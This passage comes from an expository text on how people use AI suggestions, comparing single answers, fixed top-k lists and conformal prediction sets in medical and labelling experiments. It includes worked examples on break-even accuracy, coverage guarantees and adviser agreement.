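The rule predicts the overall size of the rise almost exactly. Across the three longer lists, it predicts that about 113 of 202 physicians would choose an NSAID, and 114 did. It also predicts a steady climb, but the data show a jump and then a plateau. Each of the three groups had fewer than 70 physicians, so every observed percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction, and the plateau may be real or due to chance. In the hip-pain case, the rule predicts 73% for two alternatives, somewhat above the observed 67.8%.

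There is also reason to expect the rule to fail here. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit the economist Gérard Debreu with finding its main weakness in 1960. *Debreu's choice model* gives a version of his example in which a traveller can go by car or by blue bus, and a transport company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. If the traveller was equally likely to choose the car or the blue bus before, Luce's rule now gives each option a third, so the car's share falls from a half to a third. A sensible traveller would still drive half the time and split the other half between the two buses.

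The NSAIDs in the trial were much like the two buses, because the researchers had deliberately matched them. The share of physicians choosing an NSAID rose from 30.5% to 55.2% when the alert listed a second one. It would have stayed at 30.5% if physicians had seen the drugs as a single option, "an anti-inflammatory", so that account fails too.

Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have sorted the options into NSAIDs and everything else, and treated the number of NSAIDs as a hint about what the hospital recommended. They cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which physicians became 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when a menu grouped the aggressive treatments on one line and listed the milder ones separately. A more mundane possibility is that some physicians disliked the particular drug in the single-option alert, which a computer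 had picked at random from a longer list. If so, a second drug would give most of them an acceptable option, and a third or fourth would add little.

The 1995 result is a much bigger problem for the rule. Starting from 72% with one medicine, the rule predicts 84% with two, and the bus argument predicts no change. The observed 53% is below both. If each option has a fixed value, adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular, which is why the finding attracted so much attention and why the failure to repeat it matters.

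The rule mainly helps designers avoid over-interpreting acceptance rates. If people accept something from a list of three more often than they accept a single suggestion, they may simply have had more chances to find something they liked. Designers need an explanation such as trust or overload only if acceptance rises well beyond the baseline or falls.

### When later entries are worse

Real AI lists start with the model's best guess, and the options get worse from there. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, tested such lists with 156 people who each wrote four short emails, such as a birthday message to a manager or a confirmation of a job interview. As they typed, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, suggested phrases of up to four words. Each person wrote one email with no suggestions, one with a single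 phrase at a time, one with three and one with six.

| Phrases shown | Lists from which the writer took and kept a phrase | Time to choose a phrase | Time per email | Accepted phrases the writer then edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 196 s | – |
| 1 | 10% | 2.4 s | 188 s | 26% |
| 3 | 15% | 4.0 s | 209 s | 20% |
| 6 | 19% | 5.5 s | 247 s | 18% |

If writers accept a single suggested phrase 10% of the time, Luce's rule predicts that they will accept one of three equally attractive phrases 25% of the time, and one of six 40% of the time. The actual rates were far lower. The later phrases in the list were less likely continuations of the sentence, and writers often kept typing without looking at the list.

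Writers also selected phrases near the top of the list much more often. In lists of six, they selected the first phrase 5.8% of the time, the second 4.1%, and the fifth and sixth 1.6% each. They selected the top phrase in a list of three more often, at 7.3%, and a phrase shown alone more often still. So longer lists drew some new selections and moved others away from the top phrase. The experiment can't separate the effect of a phrase's position from the effect of its quality, because the model ordered its phrases by likelihood. Separating them would require shuffling the order.

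Non-native English speakers gained more from long lists. Overall, writers preferred three phrases: 62% called that number "just right", compared with 44% for six. Buschek and colleagues interpret the lower editing rate to mean that people found phrases that suited them better. It could also mean that people who had spent five seconds choosing were less inclined to keep editing. An email has no correct wording, so the experiment cannot settle whether the extra acceptance was a good thing. The suggestions made phrases such as "hope you are doing well" several times more common in the birthday emails and phrases with "lovely" much rarer.

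### When a list makes decisions more accurate

For questions with a right answer, a list can help in only one way that a single suggestion cannot: the right answer may be on it when the model's first choice is wrong. Whether that helps depends on three quantities. *Coverage*, C, is the share of cases in which the right answer is on the list. Let p be the chance that the person picks the right answer when it is there, and q the chance that they find it on their own when it is not. Then

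accuracy = C × p + (1 − C) × q

In the earlier example of 100 patients and a list of three diagnoses, coverage was 85%. The doctor picked the right diagnosis for 62 of the 85 patients whose list included it (p = 73%) and found it for 2 of the other 15 (q = 13%). Accuracy was therefore 64%.

An obvious standard for comparison is the policy of always taking the model's first answer, which scores the model's top-1 accuracy, T. Leave aside the answers people find off the list, so that q is 0. The list then beats the policy only if C × p is greater than T, or

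p > T ÷ C

This break-even point, T ÷ C, is how often a person would pick correctly from the useful lists by always taking the first entry. To do better, the person has to improve on the model's ranking. In the example, the break-even point is 60 ÷ 85, or 71%, just below the doctor's 73%. Correct answers found off the list lower the break-even point slightly, to (T − (1 − C) × q) ÷ C, which is 68% here.

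*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures for three models, each producing a list of three suggestions. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, an October 2026 review of oral and maxillofacial pathology, cites a study that gives both figures for ChatGPT-4.

| Task | Top-1 accuracy | Coverage of the list | Break-even |
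|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a Reddit comment | 67.2% | 94.4% | 71% |
| Object in an awkwardly angled photograph | 83.3% | 95.0% | 88% |
| Type of name in a Wikipedia sentence | 91.1% | 98.3% | 93% |
| Diagnosis in oral pathology | 61.8% | 80.2% | 77% |

People can fall well short of these figures. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, 50 people used the three-entry lists to choose one of ten labels, and they were correct 55.4% of the time. Even if all their correct answers came from the lists, p was at most 59%, well below the 71% needed. People with the lists did significantly better than people without them, but still worse than the model.

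Two features of that experiment made the model hard to match. The lists did not show which of the three entries was the model's top answer, so people could not just choose it. The model had also trained on labels from the same dataset as the test, which gave it an advantage in predicting how the dataset's annotators would label a comment. (The experiment's main purpose was to compare these fixed lists with lists of varying length.) On the photographs, people in every group, including those with no help, beat the model's top answer, but people given the fixed list did not do significantly better than those working alone.

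A list helps when people correctly move to a lower entry more often than they wrongly abandon the first one. For the emotion model, the right answer was first in 67.2 cases out of 100 and lower down in 27.2. If readers abandoned a correct first entry one time in five, they would lose 13.4 cases, and to break even they would have to pick the right answer in about half of the 27.2 cases where it was lower down. For the model that classified names, the right answer was lower down in only 7.2 cases out of 100. Readers who abandoned one correct first entry in ten would lose 9.1 cases, more than they could regain even if they chose correctly in all 7.2.

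Lists therefore help most when the model's first suggestion is often wrong but the correct answer is usually among its top few. As models improve, top-1 accuracy keeps rising towards 100%, which coverage can't exceed, so a list can add less. If a hospital replaced a weak model with a strong one, a list that used to help might start to lead to fewer correct diagnoses.

People who see a single suggestion don't always follow it, though. Suppose a doctor who sees only the top diagnosis accepts 90% of the right ones and reaches the right diagnosis in 20% of the cases where the suggestion is wrong. With a top-1 accuracy of 60%, that doctor gets 54 + 8 = 62 out of 100 patients right, against 64 for the doctor with the list. If the doctor with the single suggestion accepted 95% of the right ones, the total would be 57 + 8 = 65, one more than with the list. A designer needs an experiment that includes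 both displays to find out which is better for real users.

### The pull of the top answer

The largest experiment on forms of AI output is a 2020 dermatology study by Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Participants sorted close-up images of pigmented skin lesions into seven categories, three of them cancers or precancers. They answered once for each image, then saw one kind of help and answered again.

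Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when raters saw the model's probability for each of the seven categories. A second display showed only the probability that the lesion was malignant, and a third showed similar images with known diagnoses. Neither produced any improvement. Raters spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and opened fewer of the images as the test went on.

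The displays differed in content as well as number, so this result does not show that several suggestions work better than one. A malignancy score of 84% does not identify which cancer is present, so it could hardly help a rater choose among seven options. No group saw a single named diagnosis, which is the display that a list would replace. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, reviewed 12 studies and found that only this one compared different forms of output from the same tool. The tools in the other studies gave a malignancy score, one diagnosis, or a list of three or five.

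The raters seem to have used the seven probabilities much like a single suggestion. When they changed their answer, they almost always switched to the category with the highest probability, and they switched more often the further it was ahead of their own choice. Raters who disagreed with the model's first choice and kept their own answer had typically chosen a category the model ranked second or third, so the lower entries mainly gave people a reason to keep an answer they already had. This may depend on raters having answered before they saw the list. Someone with no initial answer to defend might search it more openly.

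The least experienced raters changed 26.0% of their answers, compared with 14.7% for experts. Experts gained 13.4% on images they were unsure about and nothing on those they were confident about.

Tschandl and colleagues then took images where the model's first choice was right and rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The 155 raters in this test had a median gain of 9.5% with the unaltered output and a median loss of 6.3% with the false output. Raters at every level of experience did worse with the false output than they had done alone.

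Showing people a list does not necessarily protect them from a wrong first answer. All seven categories were on the screen throughout, so coverage was 100% even in the falsified version. But the right answer now had a low probability beside it, and raters had learned to trust the probabilities. Coverage sets an upper limit on how often people can choose correctly from a list, but they can fall far short of it when a wrong answer is at the top with a high probability.

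When a list contains every possible answer, the break-even is the model's top-1 accuracy. The model averaged 77.7% across the seven categories on the benchmark that supplied the images, so the raters, at 77.0%, were about level with it. Pooling the model's probabilities with the answers of many raters did beat both the model and individual raters.

A newer model has produced the same pattern. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, showed 41 clinicians the probabilities that PanDerm, a model trained on more than two million skin images, gave to seven possible diagnoses. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, and PanDerm alone scored 81%. In a harder test with 128 skin conditions, 37 readers each gave their three most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the three 54% of the time without help and 63.4% with it.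 Specialists also scored each reader's first choice from 1 to 4 for how closely it matched the true diagnosis. The average rose from 2.83 to 3.08 with PanDerm's help, but PanDerm's own first choices averaged 3.6, so readers often did not take a better answer that was available to them.

### Ranked diagnoses from language models

Doctors call a list of candidate diagnoses a *differential diagnosis*, and they are trained to write one so that they don't settle on the first diagnosis that fits. A language model that produces such a list matches the way they already work. Most trials, however, compare the list with no AI help, so they don't test it against a single AI suggestion.

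In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, published in April 2025, 20 clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases. They first wrote a list of possible diagnoses unaided, then revised it using search engines and standard references, either alone or with AMIE, a language model built for diagnostic reasoning. The right diagnosis was among the clinicians' top ten in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with only search and references. AMIE's own lists included it in 59.1%. The clinicians' scores measure whether the lists they wrote included the right diagnosis, not how often they would have picked it to treat, and a clinician could have raised the score by copying AMIE's list unread. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, from July 2026, did ask for diagnoses before and after help. But all 42 of its physicians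 saw one primary diagnosis and five others, so neither study had a group that saw a single suggestion.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) directly compared a single suggestion with a fixed list in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and all of them diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. Another saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, and a third saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each. The fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and did best. Radiologists typed their answers instead of choosing from a menu.

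Compared with working alone, getting the single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and getting the list raised it by 2.5. Either gain could be due to chance, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

The groups differed more in how they handled GPT-4's mistakes. When its single diagnosis was wrong, radiologists repeated it in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. When the first entry on the list was wrong, they repeated it in 63% to 80%. They were also slightly less likely to follow a first entry that was right. The list was supposed to make them compare candidates, but they seem to have become more attached to the first one.

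Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five creates an illusion of completeness. They draw on Baruch Fischhoff's research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. In that research, people who saw more named branches paid less attention to what was missing. If the same happens here, a list would raise C and lower q in the accuracy formula. That could explain why readers did not look beyond the list, but not why they so often chose the top entry, which looks more like the behaviour of the skin-lesion raters.

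However, the two groups received different advice, because GPT-4 answered differently when the researchers asked it for one diagnosis than when they asked for five. Its single diagnosis was right in 75% of cases. The first entry on its list was right in only 65%, though the list included the right diagnosis in 80%. When it did, radiologists had to pick that diagnosis more than 81% of the time to be right more often than the first entry, and 94% of the time to match the single diagnosis that the other group saw. They also had to read about 209 words per case, compared with 63 for the other group.

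The wrong answers also came from partly different cases, seven for the list and five for the single diagnosis, and some errors are more tempting than others. The radiologists gave no initial answers, so we can't tell how many would have made the same mistake unaided. These differences could explain a good part of the gap, but at more than 30 points, they may not explain all of it.

When the researchers looked only at cases where every version of the advice was equally right or equally wrong, the order reversed. Radiologists with the list scored 95.8%, those with the single diagnosis 89.6% and those working alone 77.6%. Such high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in most of these cases, so they are weak evidence of how a list works when its first entry is wrong. In a regression that covered all the cases and controlled for whether the advice was correct, radiologists with the list again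 did worse than those with the single diagnosis. The trial gives good reason to doubt that a ranked list makes experts more sceptical of the top answer. It doesn't settle whether a list makes them less accurate, because none of the analyses compares one suggestion with a list that starts with the same suggestion.

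## Lists whose length shows the system's uncertainty

A fixed list of three diagnoses is too long for a patient whose condition is almost certain and may be too short for one who could have any of a dozen. A *conformal prediction set* is a list that grows with the model's uncertainty and contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing the method, *conformal prediction*, in the late 1990s. It works with any model that can score its possible answers.

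### How conformal prediction builds a list

The designer needs a finished model and some *calibration cases*, which have known answers and played no part in the model's training. The method then has three steps:

1. Score each calibration case. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score marks a bad miss.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, and find the threshold. With n calibration cases, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
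3. For each new case, score every possible answer in the same way, and list each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the hospital has nine past patients with confirmed diagnoses. The model gave those diagnoses probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 55%, 40%, 20% and 5%, so the scores run from 0.05 up to 0.95. The designer accepts an error rate of 20%. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 is 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.80, and the list will include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. Three new patients arrive:

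| Patient | Clot in the lung | Heart attack | Inflamed heart lining | Reflux | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | Clot |
| B | 45% | 35% | 15% | 5% | Clot, heart attack |
| C | 30% | 28% | 22% | 20% | All four |

This works because, if a new patient comes from the same population as the nine, the score of that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. In eight of the ten ranks, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the list includes the true diagnosis 80% of the time.

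This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. An overconfident model produces more high scores on the calibration cases, which raises the threshold and lengthens the lists. A poor model can therefore reach the same coverage as a good one, but its lists may be too long to use.

Lower error rates need more calibration cases. An error rate of 5% needs at least 19 patients. With only nine, the method would need a tenth smallest score, which does not exist, so it would have to list every diagnosis. Most of the experiments below used a more elaborate score called RAPS, which adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely answer down and penalises long lists.

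### What the guarantee leaves out

Across many cases, the right answer is guaranteed to be on the list at least 1 − α of the time, but this guarantee does not apply to each list separately. Suppose a hospital's lists contain the right diagnosis for 78 of 80 patients with typical symptoms and 12 of 20 with unusual ones. Coverage is 90% overall, as guaranteed, but only 60% for patients with unusual symptoms, who probably need the help most.

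Even specialists word this loosely. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a 95% set of two diseases, B and D, means the patient has one of them with 95% probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call this kind of reading a mistake and compare it to the common misunderstanding of 95% confidence intervals. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without assumptions about the data. Designers can guarantee coverage for a group, such as patients over 70, by calibrating on that group alone, if they have enough cases.

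The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. If the hospital buys a different scanner or starts admitting sicker patients, coverage may drop without any warning on the screen.

Finally, the guarantee applies to the list and does not ensure that a clinician will choose correctly from it. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested recent cancer models and found that the conformal set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how many of those cases a clinician would get right.

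### Against a fixed list of three

The emotion, photograph and name tasks behind the earlier break-even figures come from an experiment on this question. Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to one of the three tasks and one of three displays: no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set, with 50 people in each combination. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance.

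To make the lists comparable, the researchers measured how often the top-three lists missed the right answer on calibration data, then used that rate as α for the conformal sets. Both groups saw how often their lists contained the right answer, but neither saw the model's ranking or probabilities. Participants practised on 20 examples, and in the test they saw the right answer after each response.

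Accuracy was higher with conformal sets on all three tasks. The table gives the advantage as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Task | Average length of conformal set | Coverage (top three; conformal) | Answers people took from the list (top three; conformal) | Advantage of conformal sets, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a comment | 2.49 | 94.4%; 91.8% | 94%; 92% | 0.4 |
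| Object in a photograph | 1.68 | 95.0%; 94.1% | 97%; 95% | 0.5 |
| Type of name | 1.82 | 98.3%; 98.2% | 99%; 99% | 0.7 |

On the emotion task, people scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-three lists, even though the conformal sets contained the right answer slightly less often. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated how difficult the task item was. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

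Most of the benefit seems to have come from lists with a single entry, where people were most accurate. When Cresswell and colleagues reran the emotion task with a less efficient version of the method, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 entries and people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. For lists of the same length, people did about equally well with both versions, but the less efficient one produced fewer single-entry lists. The drop in accuracy is small enough to be chance, but a comparison of two models on the photograph task fits the same explanation. Replacing a model that was right 61.1% of the time with one that was right 83.3% helped people with conformal sets much more than people with top-three lists. This was because the better model's conformal sets were shorter, often with one entry, while the fixed lists still had three.

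People with conformal sets chose answers from them about as often as the stated coverage would justify, whereas people with fixed lists did so slightly more often. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the length may show people when to trust a list. But people would probably choose from any shorter list somewhat less often. And if a list omits the correct answer in 8% of cases, someone who goes outside it in 8% may still be doing so in the wrong cases.

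Conformal sets did not reliably save time. People who had them were the fastest on two tasks, but people with no help were the fastest on the emotion task. People with conformal sets were clearly faster than people with three entries only on the name task.

No group in this experiment saw the model's top answer on its own, so the results don't show whether a list of varying length is better than one suggestion. The model's top answer was right more often than people who saw conformal sets on both the emotion and name tasks, and the gap on the emotion task was eight points.

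The emphasis on list length led to an awkward finding about fairness. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to judge occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some saw ordinary conformal sets, while others saw sets calibrated separately for each group of people depicted, by age or gender, so that every group had the same coverage. Researchers had widely regarded equal coverage as the fair choice.

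Equalizing coverage across groups made the benefits less equal on all three tasks. In the photograph task, ordinary sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for younger people's photographs and 8% for older people's. With equal coverage, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people. Older people's photographs were harder for the model, so they needed longer lists to reach the same coverage, and the gap in average length between age groups grew from 0.75 entries to 3.16. Several of the estimates are statistically weak, but the direction was the same in each task. Designers who judge a list's fairness or helpfulness by its coverage may therefore make decisions worse.

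### Against a single suggestion

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) was an early comparison of conformal sets with single suggestions. Thirty people labelled 18 small images. Half the participants saw the model's top answer and half saw a conformal set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but those shown sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 in the other group, and also found its predictions more useful.

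Fifteen people per group is too few to detect anything but a large difference in accuracy. The researchers also hand-picked the images, including six where the top answer was wrong but the set contained the right one. This should have favoured the sets, so the equal scores are more striking. A display that raises trust but not accuracy could do harm if people then check its advice less.

Babbar and colleagues also found that one standard version of the method gave more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images. They therefore proposed a system that leaves some cases to the person, without a list, and calibrates on the rest, which shortens the remaining lists. In a second study, people were more accurate with this system than with ordinary conformal sets, although Cresswell and colleagues point out that hand-picked images affected that comparison too.

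The most informative experiment is much larger. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) divided 600 people equally between no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, and a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. Each person labelled 16 images and earned a bonus for each right answer. People could search the 1,000 possible labels by keyword or browse them in a tree, so anyone who rejected the model's advice could look for a better label.

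Four of each person's images were ordinary photographs like those used to train the model. The researchers distorted the other twelve with heavy blur, snow or frost to imitate the unfamiliar conditions in which a model may be used. They also sorted the images by whether they were easy or hard, and by whether their conformal sets were relatively short or long. The table gives people's accuracy for four kinds of image and, in brackets, the share of images whose right label was on the screen.

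| Images | Average length of conformal set | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

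On images that were easy for the model, whether ordinary or distorted, conformal sets did no better than the other displays and sometimes did worse. The model's top answer was right for every easy image in the test, so extra labels could only distract people from it. On hard ordinary images, short sets gave the best results, but accuracy was only 52.8% when the sets averaged about 50 labels.

The conformal sets' advantage on hard distorted images is harder to interpret, because they contained the right label for nine in ten of those images and the other displays contained it for far fewer. The comparison is therefore largely between lists with the answer and lists without it. The formal coverage guarantee did not apply to distorted images. Coverage held up because the sets grew very long, and it was nearer 80% in other samples of distorted images.

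People without any help correctly labelled 23.6% of the hard distorted images that had shorter conformal sets, about half the score of people who saw those sets. On the images with longer sets, people without help scored 52.2%, slightly more than people with conformal sets and far more than people with the top ten labels, a list that omitted the right label four times in five.

Over all 16 images, accuracy was 41% with no help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. Given the mix of images each person saw, the right label appeared about 58% of the time with the top answer, 77% with the top ten and 95% with conformal sets. Conformal sets therefore included the right label 37 points more often than the top answer did, but accuracy was only three points higher. People often failed to find the right label in a long list, while many people shown one suggestion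 made up for its errors by searching.

Their search behaviour points the same way. Zhang and colleagues counted the people who took every one of their answers from the display:

| Images | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 95% | 90% |
| Distorted | 3% | 25% | 48% |

The length of the lists accounts for some of the difference, but 60% of people with a single suggestion said they used the label tree to find a better match, compared with fewer than 30% in either list group. The radiologists who saw five diagnoses from GPT-4 also seemed reluctant to look beyond their list.

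The top-one and top-ten displays also included the model's probabilities, while the conformal sets listed labels in order of probability without the figures. Seeing the probabilities may have helped people with the top-ten display on easy images, and this difference means the results do not isolate the effect of varying the list's length. The mix of images was also far from ordinary use. In the full collection of 25,000 undistorted images, 56% had a conformal set with at most one label, so on most images the display would have looked almost the same as a single suggestion. Nearly 5% had sets of more than 100 labels.

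### Forbidding answers that are not on the list

In these experiments people could ignore the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested a strict rule, under which participants had to choose from the conformal set, and a lenient rule, under which they could also click "Other" and pick any category. The 2,751 participants sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's top answer was right 84.8% of the time.

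Across the whole range of useful error rates, people were more accurate under the strict rule, which required them to choose from the list. The rule makes an error certain whenever the right answer is missing from the list, but it also stops people from going outside the list when the right answer is on it. Suppose the list contains the right answer in 95 cases out of 100. Someone free to ignore the list picks the right answer in 80 of those cases and finds it in 2 of the other 5, for a total of 82. If the strict rule makes them lose those 2 but gain 4 in which they would have wrongly left the list, the total is 84.

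Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez checked the lenient group's answers for this pattern. It was less common for people to find the right answer when the list omitted it than to answer wrongly when the list included it. This supports the explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because some people in the second case chose a wrong answer from the list, which the strict rule would still allow.

Under the strict rule, the model also makes some decisions alone, because a list with one entry leaves the person nothing to decide. The model was considerably better at this task than the people were, so it is not surprising that limiting their choice helped. With a weaker model or more skilled people, the result could reverse.

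Under either rule, the designer has to pick an error rate. A low rate gives long lists from which people choose badly, while a high rate gives short lists that often omit the right answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez wrote an algorithm that tries different thresholds on real users and gradually discards those that lead to lower accuracy. To make it learn quickly, they assumed that anyone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list containing it, so each response is evidence about many thresholds. On all but the easier images, people were indeed more accurate on average with shorter lists. No experiment can confirm the assumption for a particular person and image, because someone who has already answered with one list can't see the image afresh with another.

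A system that raises average accuracy can still make some individual decisions worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count it as harm when a person who would have been right alone is wrong because of the system. For example, an emergency doctor might recognise a heart attack but have to choose from a list that omits it. Their method lets a designer limit how often this happens, but tests on human answers from two studies showed that less harm meant lower accuracy. Few hospitals would be likely to accept a rule that forbids a correct diagnosis, even if it raised average accuracy. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a less restrictive arrangement, in which the person first writes a list and an algorithm combines it with the model's.

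### What a person should do with a list

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the best way to use a conformal set is "underdefined". If a doctor knows that a patient has a 70% chance of a clot and a 30% chance of a heart attack, and knows how bad each possible mistake would be, decision theory identifies the best action. A conformal set of "clot, heart attack" does not show which is more likely. Researchers who call such lists helpful have rarely said what using one well would mean.

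An example shows how much such a list leaves open. Before seeing the list, a doctor thinks the patient has a 1/2 chance of reflux, a 1/3 chance of a heart attack and a 1/6 chance of a clot. The list, which has 95% coverage, contains only the heart attack and the clot. Treating the wrong condition would do 50 units of harm, and a scan that settles the question costs the equivalent of 20 units.

- The doctor might use the list to update those first beliefs, by sharing 95% between the listed diagnoses in their original proportions. A heart attack then has a probability of 63%, a clot 32% and reflux 5%. Treating for a heart attack risks an average harm of 18, so the doctor treats at once.
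- The doctor might treat the listed diagnoses as equally likely and forget the rest. The average harm from treating is now 25, so the doctor orders the scan.
- The doctor might prepare for the worst. Treatment could do 50 units of harm and the scan never costs more than 20, so again the doctor orders the scan.

Hullman and colleagues describe all three strategies, and none is clearly best. The first repeats the error of applying average coverage to a single list. A doctor who knew how often each diagnosis had proved right after every possible list could do better, but ten diagnoses can form over a thousand lists, and nobody has seen enough cases of each.

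The strongest defence of conformal sets applies to cautious people. Hullman and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues that preparing for the worst listed outcome is the best policy for someone who knows only the coverage and wants to protect against bad results. This gives conformal sets a clear use where mistakes are very harmful. The policy does not help someone who wants the best results on average, and following it could lead to a great many scans.

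Theorists have since extended this work. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives a decision rule for the worst case the coverage guarantee allows, and designs the lists to suit that rule. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives each action its own set of likely outcomes, for cases where the outcome depends on the action, as when a patient's recovery depends on the drug. These results answer the objection once someone has specified a goal, but they don't address whether people given a list would follow such rules. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) still describes a gap between progress in the methods and their practical effect, and attributes it to people rarely wanting a prediction for its own sake.

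Hullman and colleagues also question whether the guarantee fits expert work. Hospitals keep doctors in charge partly because they notice things the model has no access to, such as how a patient looks and talks. The coverage figure does not account for that knowledge, so it can be wrong for a doctor who has it. They do not conclude that designers should abandon the lists, because seeing more possibilities may prompt broader thinking, and a long list may be a useful warning even when its stated coverage is inaccurate. But they note that the measured gains over simpler displays have been small.

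Those gains come from members of the public, recruited online in all five experiments described here for tasks with everyday images, sentences and voices. Experts may use lists differently. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) proposes a study of its system with novice and experienced radiologists as a next step. In 2022 interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described two uses other than picking the right entry: checking that no condition on the list made a planned treatment dangerous, and looking for a serious condition that meant a patient should stay in hospital.

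For these uses, a doctor depends on the list to include rare and dangerous conditions, where average coverage offers the least protection. Lists could include the right answer 95% of the time and still miss a disease every time it occurred, if the disease was rare enough. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) presents a method that raises coverage for rare categories while lowering it slightly for common ones. In its simulations, an expert who always recognises the right answer on a list gains as much accuracy as the list gains coverage, while someone who picks entries at random also benefits from coverage but loses accuracy as lists get longer. Firm guarantees about dangerous errors require many dangerous cases for calibration. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (November 2026) studied three kinds of medical imaging and could certify an overall 5% limit on severe errors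 for two of them and a 1% limit for none. The data contained too few severe cases to support the 1% limit, even if the system had made no severe errors.

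## Second opinions and panels of advisers

When one model gives an emergency doctor three possible diagnoses, they are alternatives, so seeing "heart attack" in second place gives the doctor no extra reason to believe "clot in the lung" in first. But if a second model or a colleague also names a clot, the clot becomes more likely. How much more likely depends on whether the advisers' errors are independent. Two models trained on the same hospital records may both misdiagnose the same unusual patient, in which case the second adds little to the first.

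### What agreement is worth

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4% of cases. With five such advisers, the majority is right in 83.7%.

The split of the vote also matters. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 7/3, and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin counts. A majority of two to one or three to two is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. A majority of three to none or four to one is right 92.7% of the time, and a majority of five to none is right 98.6% of the time.

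Shared errors quickly weaken this evidence. In a simple model, the three advisers sometimes all copy a common source, which is right 70% of the time, and otherwise judge independently. The share of cases in which they copy equals the *error correlation* between any two of them, which is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together.

| Error correlation | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
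|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 37.0% | 92.7% |
| 0.25 | 76.3% | 52.8% | 81.9% |
| 0.5 | 74.2% | 68.5% | 76.1% |
| 0.75 | 72.1% | 84.3% | 72.5% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 100% | 70.0% |

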